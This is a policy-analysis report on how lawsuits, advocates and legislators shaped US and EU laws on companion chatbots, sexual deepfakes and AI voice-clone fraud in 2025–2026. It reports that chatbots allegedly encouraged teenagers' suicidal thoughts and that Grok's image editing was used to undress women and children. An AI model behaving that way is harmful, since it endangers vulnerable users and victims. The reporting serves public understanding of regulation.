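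Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed on January 7, 2026, to settle with Garcia. They also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* for CNN. The parties did not disclose the terms, according to The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026). Because of the settlement, no jury would decide whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death, and no appeals court would review the ruling on free speech in his case. The settlement did not affect the Raines' suit, which is against a different company.

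### Two California bills, one veto

In 2025 the California legislature passed two bills on chatbots and children. State senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243, which Garcia backed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, apps and other media for families, sponsored it. The group said it served more than 150 million parents and educators (Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*).

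SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The main gap was the knowledge requirement, since a company that never asked users their age could avoid most of the duties toward children.

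Common Sense Media, the country's best-known children's media group, called the final version watered down, and the bill's history supports that. In July 2025 the bill still required regular independent third-party audits and a public summary of the results, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, but the enacted law requires neither. Garcia and Common Sense Media disagreed about whether the bill was worth having.

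Under AB 1064, a company could not offer a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if it was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviors. These included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, having sexually explicit conversations, and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of facts or safety. Bauer-Kahan had already narrowed the bill to meet some of the industry's objections.

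Its opponents, led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that no general-purpose chatbot could meet this standard, so companies would have to exclude minors altogether. In one example summarized in California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), ordinary advice on healthy eating might encourage disordered eating in a child whose condition the chatbot had no way of knowing about. The objection was self-interested but had some force, because a company can take every reasonable precaution and still be unable to show that its model will never produce a certain kind of answer.

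Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message he argued, much as the industry had, that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. But he called the interactions the bill targeted abhorrent and promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

### The ballot measure that never reached voters

Common Sense Media then tried to bypass the governor with a ballot measure. Californians can enact a statute by popular vote, and the legislature generally cannot amend such a statute without another popular vote unless the measure allows it. In early 2026 the group and OpenAI, the company the Raines were suing, proposed the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which covered age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy, audits and enforcement.

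Other children's advocates objected to the measure and to OpenAI's part in it. In March a coalition published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California." Children Now, a California advocacy group, said the measure was full of loopholes and would be hard to enforce. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort before it went to a vote.

The measure still influenced the law that followed. According to the Assembly committee, Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill by Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan both built on its framework. The measure may also have made the industry more willing to negotiate, because companies that fear a statute they cannot easily amend have good reason to prefer a bill. In April 2026 a business coalition opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but also called it an important step in the right direction. The coalition's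 letter, California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), contrasts the ballot proposals with the legislature, where everyone can take part.

OpenAI's position had changed a great deal. In 2025 it supported the idea of a federal moratorium on state AI laws. In 2026 its vice president Ann O'Leary negotiated with the bill's authors, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved.

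On August 28, three days before the final votes, the bill's authors narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. Politico reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to reach Newsom that week to influence the bill. Novak (2026), in *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, adds that a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly. Novak also reports that it is unclear whether Altman had anything to do with the amendments. OpenAI publicly endorsed the bill shortly before it passed.

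### What Adam's Law requires

The Senate passed SB 1119, by then called Adam's Law, 39 to 0, and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4. The Raines called it "a serious and much needed step forward" in *A Victory for Children*, a statement Senator Steve Padilla's office released on August 31. Newsom signed the bill on September 10, along with 12 others on children's safety online.

Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. An operator must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). This requirement closes most of the gap in SB 243. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. For children, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and its push notifications must be off by default. A child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours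 a day, and only a parent can change these settings.

The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging children to harm themselves, discouraging them from confiding in an adult, claiming to be human or conscious, expressing romantic interest, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. AB 1064 covered much of the same behavior, but it would have barred a product that could foreseeably do these things, whereas Adam's Law requires the company to take reasonable measures to prevent them. Under Adam's Law, a company can offer its chatbot to teenagers without guaranteeing every answer, which addressed Newsom's main objection.

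Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can also sue, but over only some of the duties. They can sue if a missing crisis protocol or a disabled time limit harmed their child, but not over a skipped audit or misuse of the child's data.

The bill changed considerably in its last two months. The table compares the version the Assembly committee analyzed for its July 1 hearing with the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

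| Subject | Bill before the July hearing | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year, once the attorney general had adopted rules for them | By January 1, 2029, then every two years; companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032 |
| Who sees the audits | Full reports to the attorney general; anonymized data for researchers | Summaries to the attorney general and the public; the full report only if the attorney general requests it for cause |
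| Warning a parent | Within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk of harm | As soon as practicable after a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, or easy access to a crisis line instead |
| Families' lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages | No mention of punitive damages; emotional harm must be serious, and financial harm above $1,000 |
| Simulated relationships | Limits on excessive flattery and on claims to be human or conscious | Also limits on romance, on claims of a special bond and on encouraging emotional reliance |
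| Evidence | No stated duty to keep conversations | Conversations that show serious self-harm or a risk of it kept for at least three years |

Most of the changes to the provisions on audits and lawsuits favored the companies, but children's groups won some changes to the rules on chatbot behavior. A teachers' union, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and a group called Parent Collective had all asked for a clearer ban on simulated intimacy, and the final text partly met that request. The duty to keep conversations should also help families, because lawsuits like Garcia's and the Raines' depend heavily on chat records.

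Under the law, a company that detects a threat of self-harm can either alert the child's parents or give the child easy access to a crisis line. Separately, it must notify parents, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, made the law sound stricter by reporting that a company must alert parents if it detects a threat of self-harm. A company that does not admit users under 18 avoids most of the duties, but it must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Forlini wrote that Anthropic had negotiated its way out of the law because it does not admit minors.

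### Fourteen more states

Brennen counted 14 states that enacted companion-chatbot or similar laws in the first half of 2026. Eight were under Republican control, which shows that the issue did not depend on California's politics. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) wrote in *A view from DC* that spring that legislatures had rarely reacted so quickly on technology policy. Washington, a Democratic state, restricted "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, such as mimicking a romantic partnership. Idaho's Republican legislature also passed a chatbot bill.

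The states also differ in how they enforce their laws. Washington and Oregon both let injured people sue, and Oregon's law sets damages in advance, so a plaintiff does not need to prove the size of the loss. SB 243 already included a private right of action, though Engine calls Oregon's chatbot law the first to have one. Engine also says that Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, and that the state lets people sue for $150,000. Engine lobbies for startups, so it has reason to stress the broadest reading of the law.

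California and New York legislators repeatedly borrowed from each other's chatbot legislation. California's AB 1064 took its definition of a companion chatbot from New York's 2025 law, which dealt with suicide and self-harm. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, New York legislators reused its language in S 9051, which they passed in 2026. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute then asked California to put parts of S 9051 into SB 1119, and the Assembly committee suggested aligning the two bills.

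### Congress and the duty of care

The House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on June 29, 2026, by 267 votes to 117. House leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which the bill cleared by 11 votes. The bill deals mostly with social media and games, but it also requires safeguards and parental controls for AI chatbots. Zweifel-Keegan describes the version of the chatbot portion that a House committee approved in March as similar to the common state rules, with disclosure, breaks after three hours and mental-health safeguards.

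Many parents wanted a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to prevent certain harms to children. The House bill instead requires "reasonable policies" on a list of harms that includes threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales. The rival Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), has a duty of care that also covers eating disorders, depression and anxiety. A platform could probably satisfy the House bill by adopting and following a sensible policy, even if the design of its product kept making some children ill.

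Representative Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the House compromise, acknowledged that some parents wanted more, but told the House that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling" and would let states pass stronger laws, including a duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). That partly answers the parents, but children in states that don't pass stronger laws would get only the federal minimum. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, warned that the bill would shield social media companies in court. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic co-sponsor of KOSA, had already declared the House version "dead in the Senate," according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

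On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA and three other bills. The package would require AI companies to adopt privacy safeguards for children and create "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's chatbot use (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). KOSA's duty of care is aimed at social media platforms, so parents like Garcia would not necessarily win the same duty for chatbots even if the Senate passed the bill.

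That committee vote is the last confirmed step, and it is unclear whether the full Senate has acted since. The vote sent KOSA to the Senate floor, but the two chambers would still have to reconcile their versions (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). If they don't do so before this Congress adjourns, the next one will have to start again in January 2027.

### Age checks, lost access and moral panic

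The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects that laws protecting minors lead companies to check everyone's age. Its analyst Joe Mullin argues that although the KIDS Act does not explicitly require age verification, a platform liable for users it "knows" to be minors cannot safely rely on the ages users give. He expects platforms to turn to driver's licenses, passports, face scans and software that guesses age from behavior.

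California's answer is an age signal sent by the device. Under a 2025 law, parents who set up a phone or computer for a child will be able to enter the child's age group, which the device will send to apps without identifying the child. Chatbot companies must rely on this signal first. Adam's Law also lets a company skip age checks by protecting every user as a child, but few companies are likely to do so, because adults would face the two-hour daily limit until the company actually knew they were adults, and they would again have to prove their age. The device signal is a much better reply to EFF, provided parents set it correctly.

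EFF has also warned about lost access, though it was criticizing AB 1709, a social media bill that Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law. EFF argued that the bill defined "addictive features" so broadly that it would keep everyone under 16 off social media and cut them off from "essential information and experiences." Adam's Law addresses a similar concern about chatbots by allowing minors to use them and stating that its content rules do not prevent a chatbot from giving children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying. A company also need not notify a parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm.

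The law may still reduce minors' access indirectly. A company that bars minors avoids the risk assessments, time limits, audits and most of the liability, so a small company with few teenage users might find a ban cheaper than compliance. Character.AI has already excluded minors, although it did so after lawsuits, not because a statute required it.

A broader criticism is that the reaction to chatbots is a moral panic. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has long argued that new technologies set off cycles of exaggerated fear. The reaction to chatbots could fit this pattern. Roughly half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, and 11% use them daily, according to figures cited by the Assembly committee. With so many users, some teenagers who die by suicide will have used a chatbot even if it had no effect on them. The committee's analysis also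 describes benefits, such as comfort and company for people with little other support.

The lawsuits quote conversations in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged a child's suicidal thoughts, which is good evidence of a dangerous defect in the product. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how often the defect causes a death. This uncertainty hardly matters for safeguards that impose little burden, such as crisis referrals. It matters more for the two-hour limit, which applies to every child whose parents have not changed it, including children who use a chatbot only for homework.

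### What the parents added

Common Sense Media had professional staff, a large audience and its own research before either lawsuit. Its case for AB 1064 included a survey finding that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions, as well as tests in which chatbots gave dangerous advice. But it had no injury of its own to sue over, as Garcia and the Raines did. Their suits made private conversations public, and both companies they sued later made changes. Garcia's suit also produced the first important ruling on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

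The number of bills rose sharply after the second death became public. The Future of Privacy Forum's lists included about eight chatbot bills in 2025 and nearly 126 in 2026. The lists differ in scope, but that could hardly explain a fifteenfold increase. Most legislatures had finished their 2025 sessions before the Raines sued that August, so the earlier figure mainly reflects the period when Garcia's was the best-known case. Her lawsuit alone did not set off a national wave of bills. The Raines' suit, the Senate hearing, the attorneys general's letter and the federal order that left child-safety laws alone all came between the two sessions, so their effects are hard to separate.

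The parents clearly helped to put chatbots on the agenda, but there is less evidence that they made the laws stronger. SB 243 lost its audits between July 2025 and its passage in September, and the attention the Raines' suit drew in late August did not keep them in the bill. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 about a month after Garcia and Matthew Raine testified in Washington. A year later he signed a bill that required audits. The families' stories were the same, but the new bill no longer risked banning minors from chatbots, Newsom had publicly promised to sign something, and OpenAI had moved from opposing state laws to negotiating over them.

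SB 1119 won its first votes without Adam Raine's name. The Senate had passed the bill 39 to 0 before the July hearing, and the Assembly committee's summary of its provisions at that point did not include the title "Adam's Law." The name may have made the bill harder to veto or to weaken further in August, but legislators probably chose it for a bill they already expected to pass.

Grieving families have also been part of the long fight over social media. In February 2026 an installation in Los Angeles displayed pictures of 50 children who had died because of online harms. Yet for years the Senate passed children's online safety bills that then died in the House, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. The cost to companies may partly explain why chatbot laws passed when those bills did not. Social media companies earn money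 by keeping users scrolling, while OpenAI told California legislators that its product has no endless feed and that most teenagers use it for specific projects. If so, a daily time limit costs OpenAI fairly little. The company had also launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers two weeks before Adam's Law passed, so it had already built some of what the law requires.

A death also had little political effect until a family made it public. In November 2023, three months before Sewell Setzer died, a 13-year-old girl in Colorado died by suicide after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. News of her family's lawsuit came only in September 2025, after California's legislature had passed its first two chatbot bills.

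## What did victims of sexual deepfakes and of AI-enabled fraud obtain?

Legislators have done far more about sexual deepfakes than about AI-enabled fraud, although both rely on software that imitates a real person's face or voice. By January 9, 2026, 46 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, and Congress had passed a federal one. Fraud probably hurts more Americans, and AARP, which has about 38 million members, campaigns against it. Yet far fewer states have passed laws on AI-enabled fraud, and in July 2026 senators were still discussing what a federal law might contain.

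### How two students' cases reached Congress

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her into nude images and circulated them on Snapchat. That month, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey, including 14-year-old Francesca Mani, learned that boys had made nude images of them in the same way. Both teenagers began campaigning with their mothers. Mani lobbied legislators in New Jersey and Washington. Berry's family went to Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, who has said that Snapchat left the images up for about nine months and removed them only after his office called.

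Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and both girls helped him present it. The Senate passed it unanimously that year. Congressional leaders then put it into a year-end package but dropped it at the last moment. Representative Debbie Dingell complained about this in the House debate of April 28, 2025, published in the Congressional Record as *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025).

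Cruz reintroduced the bill in January 2025. The co-sponsors on the US Senate's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) ranged from Cory Booker, a liberal Democrat, to Marsha Blackburn, a conservative Republican. The Senate again passed the bill unanimously in February. First Lady Melania Trump, who supported it, invited Berry and Mani to meet members of Congress in March, and Berry was her guest the next day when President Trump endorsed the bill in an address to Congress. The House approved it on April 28 by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on May 19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

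Members who spoke in the House debate mostly described victims from their own districts, and none named the two teenagers, Berry and Mani. Gus Bilirakis of Florida described a teacher who had made sexual images of his students from yearbook photographs. Madeleine Dean of Pennsylvania spoke of Jack Sullivan, a 20-year-old who took his own life after two men extorted money from him by threatening to post intimate images. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky had just met the family of Elijah Heacock, who died at 16 after falling victim to an online extortion scheme. Dingell reminded members that some of their female colleagues had been targets. Berry and Mani probably mattered most at the start, when they gave Cruz a reason to write a bill. By the time of the vote, the harm was common enough that members could cite victims among their constituents and colleagues.

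### A crime that fits an existing statute

Sexual deepfakes also suit the way legislatures write criminal law. Legislators can point to a victim, define what someone did to her, and add that definition to a statute that already punishes something similar. They don't have to decide how AI models should work or create an agency to inspect them. These laws mostly burden offenders, who have no lobby to oppose them.

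The federal Act followed this template closely. Bilirakis said that the police could not fully charge the teacher because the law covered real photographs but not AI-generated ones. The Act fills that gap with a new subsection in section 223 of the Communications Act of 1934, which already punished obscene and harassing calls. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery," meaning a computer-made intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must show four more things:

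- she did not consent to publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- publishing it caused harm, or the publisher intended harm.

If the person depicted is a minor, prosecutors must instead show intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Congress took its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law that lets people sue anyone who shares such images of them without consent.

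States had been using the same method for years. Virginia, one of the first, added falsely created images in 2019 to its existing law against sharing nude pictures without consent. Ballotpedia's count of states with such laws rose from 32 to 45 between January and July 2025, so most states had acted before the federal law or at about the same time. The total of 46 slightly overstates coverage, because some of these laws cover only sexual images of children and others only those of adults. Only 18 states had passed laws on both.

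Federal law also encouraged states to punish individuals rather than platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability under state law for what their users post. California had passed a law requiring platforms to block or label election deepfakes, and in August 2025 a federal judge relied on Section 230 to bar the state from enforcing it against X and Rumble. A state that ordered platforms to remove sexual deepfakes would risk the same result, but Congress can make an exception to Section 230.

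The same judge struck down a second California law, which banned some deceptive election material outright, for violating the First Amendment. That law also defined an act and a victim, and 28 states have laws on political deepfakes. A bill can therefore be easy to draft and pass and still fail in court. Sexual deepfake laws are easier to defend in court because they restrict much less political speech and satire.

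### The 48-hour rule and its critics

Most of the controversy over the TAKE IT DOWN Act is about platforms' duty to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, identify the image and state in good faith that the person did not consent to its publication.

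The bill passed almost unanimously despite its duties on large companies, contrary to what Wilson's scheme predicts. Meta and Snap supported it. Both already prohibited such images and had systems for removing them, so complying would cost them fairly little. The penalty is also milder than the bill's sponsors suggested. The Act treats a missed deadline as an unfair or deceptive business practice, for which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek civil penalties, but it gives the victim no right to sue the platform. María Elvira Salazar, who sponsored the bill in the House, had said that a platform that missed the deadline would be as guilty as the person who made the image.

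The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the removal duty, and so did the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had spent years campaigning for laws against nonconsensual intimate images. The Initiative supported the new crime but thought the removal system was too open to misuse. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the removal duty may cover more material than the crime does. The Act's text supports this reading. A newspaper's photograph of a nude protester would not meet the definition of the crime, because she had exposed herself in public, but the removal section has no such exception.

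The Act also gives platforms a reason to remove too much. It protects a platform that takes down a lawful image in good faith, and it sets no penalty for a false request. A platform that leaves an image up while it investigates risks a fine. American copyright law has a similar notice system, but it lets the person who posted the material contest its removal and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. Critics also worried about political misuse, and Trump added to that concern when he told Congress that he would use the bill himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

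In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a memorandum on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Bond (2025) replies that the Act is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, as courts usually require of laws that restrict speech because of its content. This argument is more convincing for the criminal offense, which has a list of conditions, than for the removal duty. The better defense of the removal deadline is that intimate images spread within hours, so a careful review before removal would often come too late. But that does not explain why someone whose lawful post is removed should have no way to get it restored.

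Some lawyers who represent victims have the opposite concern, that the law may leave some victims unprotected. C.A. Goldberg's *Everything you need to know about the Take It Down Act* asks whether the Act protects a woman whose body appears in a deepfake under someone else's face. Often it will not, because the Act covers only people whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, is visible. Enforcement has begun gently. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America.

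### From the images to the tools

The federal crime requires that somebody publish an image. In 2024, Molly Kelley of Minnesota learned that an acquaintance had made nude images of her and more than 80 other women using a "nudification" service, which generates them from clothed photographs. He had apparently not shared the images, so he had committed no obvious crime. Kelley campaigned for a law against the services themselves, and Minnesota has since passed one.

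The opposition that Wilson's scheme predicts came in July 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Minnesota law as unconstitutional. Unlike most people who share fake nudes of classmates, a large AI company has the means to challenge a statute in federal court. Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law at Techdirt, despises both the apps and the way people have used xAI's chatbot, Grok, but he agrees with the company that the law is far too broad.

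The European Union went further and banned the tools in all its member countries. The European Commission had not planned the ban when it proposed its "omnibus" in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. In late December, xAI gave Grok a new image-editing feature, and users of X began using it to undress women and girls in images. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* cites an estimate by the nonprofit AI Forensics of at least 6,700 sexual images between January 5 and 6 alone. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* reports around 23,000 child sexual abuse images in 11 days.

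Within days, on January 8, the liberal group Renew Europe demanded action, according to Rolland-Calligaro's *Grok's AI porn must stop* (2026). A week later 57 members of the European Parliament, from the center right to the far left, asked the Commission to ban AI nudity apps, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). On March 11 the Commission confirmed that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making such images, even of children. By then France and Spain had been pressing for a ban in the negotiations, and they, Germany and Slovakia had threatened to block the whole package without one.

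Children's organizations also pressed for the ban. On February 10, the Internet Watch Foundation, Child Helpline International and five other bodies published a call for a global ban in INHOPE's *Unifying Voices Worldwide* (2026), and TRT World counted 107 endorsements. The 5Rights Foundation, which led a separate coalition of children's, mental-health and family groups, claims part of the credit in *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain*. Jackie Fox, an Irish mother who had won a law against online abuse after her daughter's death, spoke to members of the Parliament in March, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026).

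Renew also claims credit, since the ban began as its amendment (Renew Europe, *AI omnibus deal puts an end to nudifiers*, 2026). The order of events suggests that Grok mattered more than any of these groups, because the first political demands came weeks before the children's groups published their appeals. But the British government had already announced plans for its own ban in December 2025, after the Internet Watch Foundation and its partners campaigned for one (Internet Watch Foundation, *CSA partners from around the world join forces*). Birkland found a similar pattern after oil spills, when a sudden event helped advocates who were already organized.

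European politicians also had personal experience of the problem. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found 46 women, about one in six of the women members, and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. But only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 had pages that put their biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification tool, and some of the other results were traces in search engines. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, has also condemned AI-generated images of herself (Euronews, 2026). Few lawmakers have had a similar experience with a discriminatory hiring program.

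The European and American laws regulate different stages of the same abuse.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | Publishing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to | Supplying or using an AI system that makes such images or child sexual abuse material |
| Main target | The person who publishes; platforms must remove images on request | The company that offers the tool, and anyone who deploys it for this purpose |
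| Removal deadline | 48 hours | None |
| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison if the victim is an adult, three if a minor; civil penalties for platforms | €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover |
| Enforcement | Federal prosecutors and the FTC | National authorities and the EU's AI Office; individuals can complain or go to court |

A company can still sell a general image generator in Europe if the product has adequate technical safeguards against this use, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. This partly meets a concern of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, whose staff members Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported a ban in *Addition to the AI Act* but wanted it to spare legitimate uses.

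The EU ban on AI nudification took effect on December 2, 2026. That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, which suggests that the ban works best on companies that European courts can reach. The Commission may do better by acting against intermediaries. On the first day, it asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding the tools, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

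Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, writes that the left of the Parliament used up its bargaining power on the ban and gave way to the right on industry's priorities. The law that protects victims of sexual deepfakes also postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including systems that affect fundamental rights, until December 2027 or later, so people facing less visible harms must wait longer for protection. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, concludes that the package as a whole weakens the Act.

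### What fraud costs, and what advocates asked for

Senator Rick Scott said as he opened a hearing on AI and fraud on July 29, 2026, that Americans over 60 lost $7.7 billion to scams in 2025. Deborah Del Mastro of California told the senators that scammers had cloned her daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping and kept her in fear for five and a half hours. IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026) also describes a deepfake of a surgeon that promoted a fake product.

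Scott's figure and the FTC's totals cover scams of every kind, so neither is an estimate of losses to AI-enabled fraud. People of all ages reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2024, including nearly $3 billion lost to impostors. Many victims report nothing. The agency estimated that older adults might have lost as much as $61.5 billion in 2023, although they reported only about $1.9 billion. *AI-powered scams cost Americans billions; here's why it could get worse* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) puts losses to AI-powered scams alone in the billions. That is plausible, but people who receive a convincing call often cannot tell whether software produced the voice.

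Businesses are also victims of AI-enabled fraud. Federal prosecutors have charged three men over a $129 million scheme that used AI to impersonate executives, according to WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026).

AARP's main campaign in the states seeks rules on cryptocurrency kiosks, machines where scammers often send victims to deposit cash (*States Take Aim at Combating Crypto ATM Fraud*, 2026). The laws it supports typically limit each customer's daily deposits, require warnings and provide for refunds. The campaign has little to do with AI, but these measures can protect people whether or not the caller's voice was cloned.

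Consumer Reports has focused more on the technology. In 2025 it tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical way to check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. It wanted companies to verify consent, watermark their output and collect payment details to help trace misuse. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the senior Democrat at the July hearing, wrote to companies including OpenAI and Meta to ask how they protect older and disabled people. Senators also discussed a bill for a national anti-scam strategy.

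### Which rules on fraud are binding

Federal agencies moved faster than legislatures because they could use existing laws. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, on February 8, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A caller who uses one generally needs the recipient's prior consent, and recipients can sue for at least $500 per illegal call. The FCC later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million, and the company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million.

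The ruling is useful against callers and telephone companies that regulators can find, but much less so against criminals who hide their identities, because someone willing to fake a kidnapping will also ignore consent rules for robocalls.

The FTC's impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024, prohibits posing as a business or government agency and makes it easier for the FTC to recover victims' money. It does not cover the impersonation of individuals, such as a scammer posing as a victim's daughter. In 2024 the agency proposed extending the rule to such cases, and to companies that supply the means of impersonation when they know or should know of the misuse. In September 2026 the rule was still called the Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses, and the FTC was asking for comments on a different addition. According to Newsroom America, that addition concerned platforms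 whose ad-optimization systems may help impersonation scams.

A few states have passed criminal laws on AI-enabled fraud. In 2025, Pennsylvania made it a felony to create or distribute a forged digital likeness to defraud someone. A Texas law of the same year covers financial exploitation through artificially generated media. New Jersey punishes people who make or share deepfakes to further other crimes, which can include fraud. The New Jersey law owes much to Francesca Mani, who campaigned against sexual deepfakes.

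These laws are still far fewer than those on sexual deepfakes. Ballotpedia lists fraud only among the "other topics" covered by the deepfake laws that states passed in the first half of 2025.

### Why fraud produced fewer AI laws

Much of the difference arose because fraud was already illegal. The federal wire-fraud statute covers deception by a fake voice as well as by a fake letter, and allows up to 20 years in prison. A prosecutor who can find the person behind a cloned voice does not need a new criminal offense, so creating one, which helped victims of sexual deepfakes, would have done little for fraud victims. The teacher in Florida, at least as Bilirakis described the law, had no existing offense to rely on.

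Shame is a poor explanation for the difference in what the two groups obtained. Victims of fraud often feel foolish and keep quiet, but victims of sexual deepfakes have at least as much reason to hide. It may matter more that some fraud victims do not know AI was involved. A telephone call also usually leaves no recording, while a sexual image remains as evidence. A sympathetic parent did speak publicly about fraud, but that was not enough to produce a federal law. Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother, told a Senate subcommittee in June 2023 about a fake kidnapping that used what sounded like her daughter's voice, four months before anyone made the images of Berry and Mani.

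Many scammers work from abroad, which makes another American criminal statute less useful against them. The police can easily reach students who make sexual images of their classmates. But legislators sometimes act despite distance, as the EU did when it banned nudification sites, many of which are also outside the countries whose residents use them.

Resistance from banks helps explain why fraud victims have not won a broader right to refunds. Federal law generally requires a bank to refund a transfer that a thief makes from a customer's account, but usually not one that a scammer tricks the customer into making. Consumer groups want Congress to close this gap. Banks object that they would be paying for crimes they did not commit and that refunds would make customers careless. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most victims of such scams, up to £85,000, with the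 sending and receiving institutions splitting the cost. The rule does not mention AI, but it would help someone like Del Mastro more than making voice cloning a crime would.

AARP has likewise put much of its effort into how money is paid and transferred, although it has the members and staff to campaign for AI laws in every state. A count of AI statutes therefore understates what it has won. It may also have chosen kiosks because the companies that run them have far less political influence than the banks and were likely to put up less opposition.

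## What did performers, other creators and unions win, in statute and by contract?

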